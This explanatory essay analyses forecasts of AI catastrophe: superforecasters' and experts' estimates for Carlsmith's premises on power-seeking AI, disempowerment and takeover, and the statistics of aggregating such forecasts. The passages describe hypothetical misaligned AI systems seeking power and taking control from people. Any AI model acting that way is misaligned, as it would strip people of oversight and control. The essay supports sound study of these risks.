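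Much of this dispute is about how useful warnings would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave disempowerment a 95% chance in his review, thought there were many ways for the world to get no suitable warning, and he doubted that it would respond adequately to one. Soares argued that a useful warning has to come from a system strong enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop, and he expected few systems to fall in that range. The panel's 5% looks reasonable if AI gets stronger gradually, since many systems should then fall in the range, but much too low if AI passes through it in a few months.

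The fifth premise applies only if the fourth is true, meaning misaligned AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. The ordinary safeguards must then have failed badly, which makes 5% harder to defend. But a trillion dollars was only about 1% of world output in 2021. A loss of that size would alarm every government while leaving nearly all of the world's economy and armed forces in place to respond, and this supports the 5% figure.

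The deadline also lowers the panel's answers. If APS systems become feasible in 2060, only disasters in the next ten years count. Some forecasters may have answered 5% because they expected people to stay in control permanently, and others because they thought people would lose control only after the deadline.

Unlike the others, the last premise is partly about values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the AI systems in charge might have values only slightly different from people's, or even better ones. A record of predicting elections doesn't help anyone decide whether such a future would be a catastrophe. A reader who thinks permanent loss of control is terrible by definition would put the premise near 100% rather than the panel's 40%, which would multiply the panel's implied risk by about 2.5.

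### Why the panel has three different totals

The panel's May 2023 medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but its median was 1% when it was asked about all six together. It also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it loses control of AGI.

Critics of Carlsmith's method attribute the gap between 0.2% and 1% to what they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting an event into many steps can make it look too unlikely, partly because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each have a 95% probability, the chance of all six happening is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who lowers each estimate to 80% would get 26%.

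A forecaster can also commit the fallacy by failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose she thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful world, there is a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 2% chance that such a failure leads to a takeover. In a careless world, the chances are 80% and 50%. The overall chance of a failure is 45%. For the second step, she might average 2% and 50% to get 26%, which gives a total of about 12%. But if a failure has happened, the world is probably careless, so the correct probability for the second step is about 45% and the correct total is about 20%.

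To check for this problem, Good Judgment's survey asked the reviewers to compare the product of their six answers with the probability they would have given directly, and to say whether the two differed significantly. Carlsmith's format doesn't always push estimates down, though. People also make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, when they accept a plausible story without noticing how many separate things have to happen for it to come true.

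Soares and Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, also objected to the choice of steps. Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, so doubt about any of them lowers the estimated risk. Someone could just as well list everything that must go right for humanity to reach a safe position, and doubt about any item would raise the estimate. Lifland also pointed out that some disasters don't fit the six premises, such as one caused by a system that people deploy even though it doesn't look attractive. A forecaster who had such cases in mind might include them in a direct answer, even though the question was about the six premises.

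Multiplying the median forecasts for each step also doesn't generally give the median of the individual forecasters' products. Suppose three people forecast two steps. Ann gives 90% and 20%, Bob gives 20% and 90%, and Cat gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the individual products are 18%, 18% and 1%, with a median of 18%. If Cat changes both her answers to 95%, the step medians rise to 90% and multiply to 81%, while the median product is still 18%.

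This effect must have been large in Good Judgment's data. In September 2022 the reviewers' medians multiplied to about 0.9%, three times their median direct answer of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product was about 0.2%, a fifth of the median direct answer of 1%. The multiple-stage fallacy makes a product too low, so it can't explain the first gap and need not explain all of the second. Some reviewers also gave inconsistent answers. One gave the last premise 10% and the whole chain 15%, which is impossible if both answers follow the definitions. The direct 1% is the better figure to quote because it is the median of totals that people gave, while 0.2% might not be close to any forecaster's view.

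The 6% is easier to reconcile with the 1%. The panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the 6% contributes about 2.4 percentage points to the overall risk (0.4 × 6%). It also covers harm up to 2200, while the 1% covers harm only up to 2070, and it includes any loss of control over AGI, whether or not Carlsmith's six premises describe it. The two figures are consistent if more than half of the risk comes after 2070. The 6% is more relevant for someone who already expects AGI within a few decades, because the 1% is low in large part due to the panel's doubt about timing.

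### What the XPT asked instead

None of the XPT's 59 questions was about how hard alignment would be. Two were about the damage AI might do. One covered catastrophe, defined as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The other covered extinction, which included any case in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
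|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger and colleagues report that neither group changed the other's views much. The superforecasters still thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one.

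FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it paid people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. The top fifth of superforecasters at this task gave extinction by 2100 only a 0.088% chance. This is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried. Superforecasters beat experts at the task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

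These numbers are a poor guide to what superforecasters think about alignment. When the teams explained their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, they argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Several teams stressed that some groups would be very hard to reach, such as the roughly two million people who live in the Sahara and the perhaps 10,000 who belong to uncontacted tribes. To cause extinction, an AI would have to hunt down even these people, who posed no threat to it. This is a good argument against extinction, but it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. A forecaster could expect misaligned AI to take control of every government and still put the probability of extinction at 0.38%.

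The teams discussed misalignment as a secondary topic. Some participants worried that society would spend too little on preventing it because the risk sounds strange, or that people would get only a few attempts at alignment if AI improved suddenly. But the forecast also covers deliberate misuse, so even a high number wouldn't have shown that superforecasters expected alignment to fail.

In the follow-up survey, FRI asked 78 superforecasters and 23 experts for the chance of human extinction, assuming that AGI or transformative AI has arrived by 2070. This assumption separates the danger of advanced AI from the question of when it will arrive.

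| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption about arrival | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The top row includes only tournament forecasts from people who also answered the follow-up, so the superforecasters' figure is 0.225% rather than 0.38%. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 more than quadruples their forecast for 2100. It also brings them somewhat closer to the experts, whose median is then about six times theirs, down from about nine times. When the forecast period extends another century, the experts' median is only a little over twice as high as the superforecasters'. The comparison is rough because the follow-up's questions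 about extinction didn't define it or specify that AI must cause it.

The 3% for 2200 is also fairly close to the 6% from Good Judgment's panel. Both forecasts assume AGI by 2070, and Good Judgment's should be higher because it covers a wider range of bad outcomes. The two panels of superforecasters gave similar forecasts despite answering separately and using different definitions of AGI, so the 6% is probably not just a result of who happened to take part.

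### Samotsvety's takeover forecast

In 2022, Samotsvety asked 11 of its forecasters for the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe prevents APS systems first. Their combined answer was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team combined the forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gives extreme probabilities more weight than an ordinary mean does.

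Takeover is a better proxy for alignment than extinction, because misaligned AI can't take over unless someone has built it. A forecaster who gives takeover a 25% chance must therefore give at least that much to alignment going wrong. The forecast sets no upper limit, so two people who both give 25% could disagree widely about alignment. One might think that misaligned systems are almost certain but that people will usually contain them, while the other thinks that such systems are unlikely but would nearly always take over.

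Samotsvety also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, with individual forecasters' answers ranging from 4% to 98%. Good Judgment's panel gave 6% to a similar question with a deadline of 2200. Samotsvety's question doesn't have that deadline and covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including through misuse, but these differences seem too small to explain odds almost ten times as high.

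Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. Samotsvety acknowledges that adding several members through social connections gave the team more ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, in which worry about AI is common. To check for this effect, it calculated separate results for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in the movement before joining. Their combined forecast was 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe given AGI. Both are well below the full team's forecasts, but the 23% is still nearly four times the Good Judgment panel's 6%.

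When Samotsvety's members discussed Carlsmith's report, almost all of them seemed to give at least a 5% chance to disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism. The corresponding figure from Good Judgment's medians is 0.5%. Both groups were accurate short-range forecasters and had considered the same six premises, yet their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. Most of Samotsvety's members aren't superforecasters, but their 25% shows that good forecasters who have examined the argument can give estimates far above 1%.

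### What surveys have asked since

No survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked superforecasters Carlsmith's question about alignment difficulty again. LEAP would be the natural place to ask it. Its ninth wave covered major risks from AI, but forecasts of harm, like the XPT's, don't isolate views about alignment because they also depend on views about timing, misuse and how well people respond.

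The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) other projects also concentrate on outcomes. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics who were mainly superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while worried experts put it at 20%. FRI also asked eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, how much the answers to nearer-term questions would change their forecasts of extinction from AI.

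The direct evidence about alignment therefore dates from September 2022 to May 2023 and is more than three years old as of October 2026. LEAP's superforecasters noticeably raised their estimates of AI's importance in only nine months between 2025 and 2026, so their views on alignment could have changed a lot since 2023, though it isn't obvious in which direction. A superforecaster who has since watched AI systems become more capable would probably give the first premise a higher probability, but might have become either more or less confident that people can control them. FRI could find out by asking LEAP's superforecasters about the third, fourth and fifth premises in their original wording.

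## How to measure the division and choose an average

Most surveys of superforecasters publish only aggregates, so outsiders can't see how individual answers are spread around the median. For Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, however, a public spreadsheet lists the answers that each of the 21 reviewers gave in September 2022, before they had discussed the questions. The spreadsheet also gives the medians for the whole panel, and every other figure below about these reviewers is calculated from its entries.

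One reviewer answered each question twice, for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the two answers. Another entered 0.01% for several questions but seemed, from the written review, to mean something else, so Carlsmith replaced those entries with phrases such as "No answer" and "Well below .5%". Two other reviewers answered the question about overall catastrophe with "Less than 1%" and "20% or around 0%". That leaves 21 usable numbers on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 20 on alignment difficulty and 18 on overall catastrophe.

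### Similar spreads, different shapes

| Answer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Alignment is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 4 |
| 21–40% | 2 | 4 |
| 41–59% | 0 | 5 |
| 60–79% | 5 | 3 |
| 80–100% | 9 | 4 |

The usual measures make the two questions look about equally divisive. The standard deviation is 0.31 for APS systems and 0.28 for alignment difficulty. The quartiles are 35% and 90% for APS systems and about 39% and 70% for alignment, though another common rule for calculating quartiles gives 27.5% as the lower one for APS systems.

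The reviewers' answers split into two groups on APS systems but not on alignment difficulty. Seven reviewers gave APS systems a probability of 35% or less, with a median of 15%, and fourteen gave 60% or more, with a median of 82.5%. Nobody answered in between. The answers on alignment difficulty are spread almost evenly, with a small cluster at exactly 50%, and half of them lie between 37.5% and 60%.

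With only 21 people, the gap could be due to chance. If the reviewers' answers were spread at random between the lowest and the highest, a gap of at least 25 points would appear about 3% of the time. That figure is a bit too low, because people round their answers and it's easy to find something odd in a data set after looking at it. But if the answers clustered around a single value, a gap in the middle would be even less likely, so two clusters seem the better description.

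The median means something different depending on whether the answers form one broad hump or two clusters. If they form one hump, people plausibly hold roughly the same view and differ in how they weigh the details. The median is then close to what many of them think, and asking more people locates the centre of the hump more precisely. If the answers form two clusters, people may have two ways of reasoning or two readings of the question. Asking more people then gives a better estimate of how many belong to each cluster, but the median may still be a view that few of them hold.

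A median between two clusters also depends heavily on who is invited. If Good Judgment had replaced four of the fourteen reviewers in the upper cluster with people who answered 35% or less, the median for APS systems would have fallen from 67.5% to 35%. A similar change would affect the alignment question much less. Replacing the four highest answers with 20% would lower that median from 50% to 40%.

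The standard deviation also hides differences among small probabilities. For Carlsmith's fourth premise, that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, it is 0.28, the same as for alignment difficulty. Yet answers to the fourth premise range from 0.001% to 100%, and five of them are 3% or lower. Answers of 0.001% and 3% differ by a factor of 3,000 but contribute almost equally to the standard deviation. For premises where many answers are small, the spread in log-odds is also worth checking.

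### Whether the same people hold both views

The panel may contain two camps, one that expects powerful AI and worries about controlling it and another that does neither. A table of each person's answers to both questions can show whether it does. The median for each question isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the same people hold both views.

| | Alignment difficulty 50% or more | Alignment difficulty below 50% |
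|---|---|---|
| APS systems likely (60% or more) | 7 | 7 |
| APS systems unlikely (35% or less) | 4 | 2 |

Among the reviewers who think APS systems are likely, opinion on alignment is evenly split. Those who think APS systems are unlikely lean towards alignment being hard, but there are only six of them. Four reviewers, two in each row, answered exactly 50% on alignment. Moving them to the right-hand column changes the top row to 5 and 9 and the bottom row to 2 and 4, which removes the bottom row's apparent lean towards difficulty.

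Answers to the two questions are nearly unrelated by other measures too. The median for alignment difficulty is 49.5% among those who think APS systems are likely and 50% among those who don't. The correlation between the two sets of answers is about 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. So the panel's division over timelines doesn't explain its division over alignment. A reader who agrees with the fourteen about timelines still has to decide what to think about alignment, because the fourteen disagree about it among themselves.

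The four answers of exactly 50% are hard to interpret. A reviewer might have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or might have had no idea. Two of the four came from the reviewers who gave APS systems the lowest probabilities, 5% and 9%. The alignment question assumes such systems are feasible, and these two reviewers may have had little reason to think hard about a world they considered unlikely.

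The table does help to explain the forecasts of overall catastrophe. Every clear answer of 5% or more came from the seven reviewers in the top left cell, who think that APS systems are likely and that alignment has at least an even chance of being difficult. Their median probability of catastrophe is 5%, the same as Carlsmith's own estimate. Among the 11 other reviewers who gave a clear number, the median is 0.1% and the highest answer is 0.5%. (The reviewer who wrote "20% or around 0%" could be an exception.) We would expect people who give high probabilities to the early premises to give higher totals too. But a reader who saw only the panel's median of about 0.3% would not know that a third of the panel had a median of 5%.

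Knowledge of AI might also divide the panel. The ten reviewers whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median of 65% for alignment difficulty, while the ten others who answered had a median of 40%. If the labels had nothing to do with the answers, a difference in ranking as large as this one would arise about one time in 20. That is suggestive, but someone could look for such a difference in any of seven columns, which makes it more likely that one would appear by chance. With only ten people in each group, one answer can also move a median a lot. If one expert had answered 50% instead of 70%, the experts' median would have been 55%.

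The experts also did not expect worse outcomes than the other reviewers. Their median was 13.5% for the fourth premise, compared with 40% for the others, and 0.15% for overall catastrophe, compared with 0.35%. Knowing more about AI would seem to make superforecasters more worried if a summary quoted only the alignment figures, and less worried if it quoted only the fourth premise.

### Four averages

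There are several ways to turn a panel's answers into one aggregate. The five imaginary forecasters who answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80% show how far the results can differ:

- The median is 10%.
- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, 27%.
- A trimmed mean leaves out some answers at each end before averaging. Without the 1% and the 80%, it is 18%.
- The geometric mean of odds, or "pooled odds", averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 15%.

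Trimming can also be combined with pooled odds, as in Samotsvety's takeover forecast. The next table shows the result of each rule for the 21 reviewers' answers, with the highest and lowest answers removed where the rule includes trimming.

| Rule | APS systems feasible | Alignment is difficult | Overall catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 67.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Mean | 59% | 51% | 2.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 60% | 51% | 2.0% |
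| Pooled odds | 60% | 56% or 62% | 0.09% or 0.34% |
| Trimmed pooled odds | 62% | 55% or 58% | 0.13% |

(The spreadsheet rounds the median for catastrophe to 0.3%.)

For APS systems, the averaging rules give results less than nine percentage points apart, so the choice between them makes little practical difference. But the mean, 59%, falls in the gap between the two clusters, at a value no reviewer gave.

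Two reviewers answered 100% for alignment difficulty. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so one has to replace those answers with something lower before pooling. The pooled figure is 56% if they are replaced with 99%, 62% with 99.9%, and 67% with 99.99%. These differences don't reflect the reviewers' views, since someone who types "100%" probably hasn't considered whether 99% or 99.99% would describe their view better. Dropping the highest and lowest answers doesn't solve the problem, because one answer of 100% remains. Dropping two from each end gives 52%, close to the mean and the median.

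The forecaster who gave the 0.01% that Carlsmith removed may not have meant it literally. If Carlsmith had left it in the column for alignment difficulty, the median would have stayed at 50% and the mean would have fallen from 51% to 49%. Pooled odds, with the two certain answers cut to 99%, would have fallen from 56% to 45%, changing the panel's answer from "probably difficult" to "probably not".

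The choice of average matters most for overall catastrophe, where the mean is about ten times the median. Five of the 18 answers are 5% or higher, and they make up 94% of the sum of all the answers. One of the five is the 15% from the reviewer whose other answers made such a high figure impossible. Multiplying that reviewer's probabilities for the six premises gives about 0.4% instead, which lowers the panel's mean to 1.8%, still seven times the median.

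Pooled odds have the opposite weakness here, because they depend on the smallest answers. Three reviewers gave totals of 0.000009%, 0.000002% and zero. Replacing only the zero with 0.000001% gives a pooled figure of 0.09%, while replacing all three totals with 0.01% gives 0.34%. The three totals are also close to the product of each reviewer's own answers to the six premises, so they may reflect the effect of multiplying six numbers more than a considered belief that the risk is one in 50 million rather than, say, one in 100,000.

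### Choosing between them

A blog post called *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the panel's probabilities. If one member is right, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which member is right, the mean is the best estimate because each answer is equally likely to be the right one. The post also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. The benefit of a safety measure that would prevent a catastrophe is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe. A one-in-four chance that the risk is 5% justifies a lot of government spending, even if the risk is otherwise close to zero.

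The post's other main objection to pooled odds is that they can be inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third. But pooling the odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. The same thing could happen to a panel's forecasts that AGI will arrive before 2043, between 2043 and 2070, or later. The three numbers can be scaled up to total 100%, but then the probability of AGI before 2043 depends on whether anyone asked about the other periods.

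Commenters on the post replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people say a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. One commenter also simulated experts who look at the same unfolding evidence at different times without knowing who looked last. Those who look later tend to know more and give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities. The same commenter said that Metaculus results also favour the median or log-odds over the mean for single yes-or-no questions.

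The disagreement is mostly about whether extreme answers deserve extra trust. In the simulation they do, because an extreme answer is a sign that the forecaster has seen more evidence. It is doubtful that they do among Good Judgment's reviewers. Of the two who answered 100% on alignment difficulty, one put the probability of the fourth premise, a trillion-dollar failure, at 0.001% and the other put it at 100%. They can't both have had evidence that justified such confidence.

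The Metaculus record is relevant evidence in general, but it covers questions that resolved, and it doesn't show how to treat an answer of 0.000002%. For this panel, the median best describes a typical reviewer, and the mean is the better input to a decision about catastrophe, as long as the reader thinks the five more worried reviewers could be right. A reader who is sure those five resemble the tenth lottery player should use the median for both purposes. Pooled odds seem a poor choice for any question where some answers are 0% or 100%, unless the conclusion stays the same under several ways of replacing those answers.

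### Pushing an average away from 50%

Forecasting teams often take one more step, called extremizing, in which they move an average further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, 60% becomes 73% and 90% becomes 99.6%, while 50% stays where it is. A value below 1 moves the average towards 50%, and the team has also found cases where that works best, presumably because the original forecasts were much too confident.

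One reason to extremize is that random errors pull the mean towards the middle. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a mistake can raise someone's answer by at most one point but can lower it by much more. This doesn't affect the median, since about as many people err upwards as downwards. The second reason applies to the median too. Each forecaster stays closer to 50% to allow for information they know they lack, but other members of the panel may have that information. If many people say 60%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

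Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the IARPA tournament. They looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score, separately for forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question and those who rated themselves as less expert.

| Forecasters and aggregate | Best a | Score without extremizing | Score with extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
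| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved the score in all four cases. It helped the median less than the mean, and the experts less than the others, as expected from the two reasons. The improvements are probably slightly overstated, because the team fitted each a to the same questions it used to measure the scores.

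How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with coins. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads, and someone picks one at random and flips it. An observer who sees one flip land heads correctly concludes that there is a 2/3 chance the coin has two heads. If two observers saw the same flip, their combined answer should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin and both landed heads, it should be 4/5. Both observers forecast 2/3 in either case, so their forecasts alone can't show which combined answer is right.

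The right way to combine forecasts also depends on the probability the experts started from. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example where two experts find independent evidence and both end up at 25%. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and together they should reach 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined forecast should be 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines extremizing as moving away from the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence, rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast. The paper also shows that when experts share much of their information, the best aggregate can be less extreme than the average.

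The starting point for rain in Phoenix comes from weather records. No such record exists for the feasibility of APS systems or the difficulty of aligning them, so it isn't clear which direction counts as more extreme. A reader who thinks most century-long predictions about technology fail might start at 20% and see the panel's 67.5% as a strong "yes", while one who thinks engineers eventually build anything physically possible might start at 90% and see it as a "no".

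### Why two clusters are a poor case for extremizing

Applying the formula to the panel's medians with a = 2.5 gives strange results. The median for alignment difficulty stays at 50%, while the median for catastrophe falls from 0.25% to about one in three million. The median for APS systems rises from 67.5% to 86%. That is higher than the 82.5% median among the fourteen reviewers who think such systems are likely, even though a third of the panel thinks they are unlikely.

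That could only be right if the fourteen hold separate pieces of evidence that add up to more than any one of them knows. If all 21 had started from 50% and each had found independent evidence, it would be correct to add their log-odds, which would give a 99.99% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. But they had all just read the same long report about AI, so that figure would be absurd. Satopää and colleagues expect the need for extremizing to fall when forecasters share resources or collaborate and when the problem is hard. The same applies to the panel's later forecasts, which it made after months of discussion.

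There are two serious arguments on the other side. In the model Satopää and colleagues use, forecasters with the same information always give the same forecast, so a wide spread is a sign that their information differs. They also prove that, on any non-trivial problem, moving a certain kind of average slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. But their model assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It also assumes the event starts with a 50% chance. A forecaster who misunderstands "strategic awareness" or uses a bad analogy will also differ from the others, and pooling that answer with theirs adds no information.

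Baron and colleagues, on the other hand, see no clear reason to extremize less when forecasts vary more but have the same average. If the variation is random error, more of it pulls the mean further towards 50%, so the mean needs a bigger correction. This is convincing when the answers scatter around a single value in log-odds, as their model assumes. But that kind of scatter would put many of the answers on APS systems in the middle, where there are none. If the two clusters come from two ways of thinking about the question, a reader who can't tell which is right should mix them. Weighting each cluster by its size gives the mean of 59% again, and there is no good reason to extremize it.

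We also have no way to choose a. Baron and colleagues fitted theirs to 80 questions whose outcomes they knew, but nobody has a set of resolved questions about the feasibility of new kinds of AI fifty years ahead. A value that suits questions about elections and treaties within a year may not suit those.

### What to report beside a single number

A median with its quartiles is better than a median alone, but it wouldn't have revealed the two clusters, because quartiles of 35% and 90% would fit a single skewed cluster just as well. Counting the forecasts in each of a few ranges takes hardly more space and shows the gap. For APS systems, a fair one-line report would be: "21 reviewers, answering alone in September 2022; median 67.5%; fourteen between 60% and 91.5%, seven between 5% and 35%."

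For questions with very small answers, the report should give the median, the mean, and the number of people responsible for the difference between them. For overall catastrophe, that would be "18 clear answers; median 0.25%, mean 2.6%; five answers of 5% or more." If the aggregate uses pooled odds, the report should also give the values that replaced 0% and 100%, and the result with at least one other choice of replacement values. It should mention any answers given in words and how the analyst treated them.

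When a survey asks the same people several questions, the organisers should publish each person's answers side by side, without names if necessary. Good Judgment's spreadsheet does this for September 2022 but not for the final round in May 2023, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters in the lower cluster on APS systems changed their minds or new members outnumbered them.

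## How to find out why the forecasters disagree

Good Judgment's reviewers split into two groups over whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but we can't tell why from their numbers alone. Such a split has at least four possible causes, and each leaves different evidence.

Forecasters may disagree because they read the question differently. If so, their written explanations will describe different events, and the gap between their forecasts should shrink when someone defines the disputed term. The reviewer who answered twice, for two meanings of "strategic awareness", noticed the ambiguity, but others may have picked one meaning without realizing there was another.

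The forecasters may also have different information. If one knows of an experiment that another has missed, their forecasts should move closer once they share what they know, or once someone asks both to assume the same result.

Some of the disagreement may be noise, meaning random error from carelessness or haste. A noisy forecaster gives different answers to the same question on different days, or answers that contradict each other. The superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey gave contradictory answers about very fast economic growth, with a lower median probability that it would happen by 2100 than by 2070.

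Forecasters may also disagree because they start from different assumptions about how the world changes. One expects a new technology to spread slowly because most have, while another thinks that machines smarter than people would make the past a poor guide. Such a disagreement persists even when both sides know the same facts and can explain each other's arguments, and they may draw opposite conclusions from the same news.

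### Telling information from noise

The BIN model, from *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), defines information and noise precisely. In the model, all the evidence about an event adds up to a score, and the event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster works from an imperfect reading of that score. Bias is the average difference between the readings and the true scores. Information is the covariance between the two, or how closely the readings rise and fall with the true scores. Noise is the remaining variation in the readings, which is unrelated to whether the event happens.

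Suppose three people forecast 100 events, half of which happen. Priya says 80% for the events that happen and 20% for the rest, so her answers vary only because of information. Tom tosses a coin to choose between 80% and 20%, so his answers vary only because of noise. Lena always says ten points more than Priya, so she has the same information and an upward bias. If Priya said 80% and Tom said 20% for a single event, nobody could tell from those two numbers which of them had information.

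To separate bias, information and noise, researchers need a long list of questions with known answers, and the IARPA tournament provided one. The tournament had improved forecasts through training, teamwork and the selection of talented people. According to a summary from the business school INSEAD, *Bias Information Noise*, all three methods worked partly by reducing noise. A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. So averaging a panel's forecasts removes much of the problem if the disagreement is mostly noise, but if half the panel shares a mistaken assumption, the average keeps about half of the resulting error.

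Nobody has a list of resolved questions about AGI, so finding out why forecasters disagree about it requires watching what happens when they argue, learn something new or answer the same question twice.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tried this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent April and May examining the danger from AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

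The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it leaves out a future in which AI permanently rules a large and productive human population.

| Chance of existential catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
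|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still had a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about 8% in log-odds, and the arguments probably account for less than that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project started. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typo, five raised their forecasts, and four lowered them.

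### Whether they had listened to each other

Some people thought the XPT's forecasters failed to agree because they hadn't engaged enough. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that his team posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who also took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that people could understand the case for AI risk after a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions.

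If the gap came from too little engagement, a more intensive project should have narrowed it a lot. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the collaboration, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could transform the world within decades, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarize each other's views.

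In a closing survey, participants named the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew, for example, that the sceptics distrusted theories without real-life examples and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics knew that their opponents thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that commercial incentives would make developers careless.

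Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the engagement explanation in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the sceptics' list lacked the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This omission matters because the argument reverses the sceptics' framing of the problem. The groups may also have understood each other less well than their lists suggest, since a person can repeat an argument accurately without having thought through what follows from it. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

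The way FRI chose the sceptics also limits the test. They had already spent four months in the XPT and ended with forecasts below 1%, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The collaboration shows that some superforecasters remain sceptical after 80 hours of work, but a typical XPT superforecaster might have moved further.

Laird's and McCluskey's complaints are therefore still a reason to distrust the exact XPT medians, especially the very small ones, but not a good reason to assume that superforecasters would have agreed with the worried experts if they had read more.

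### Which news would change their minds

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, learning what happens should bring their forecasts closer together. FRI tests this with a measure called value of information. A question has a high value of information for a forecaster if she expects its answer to change her forecast a lot.

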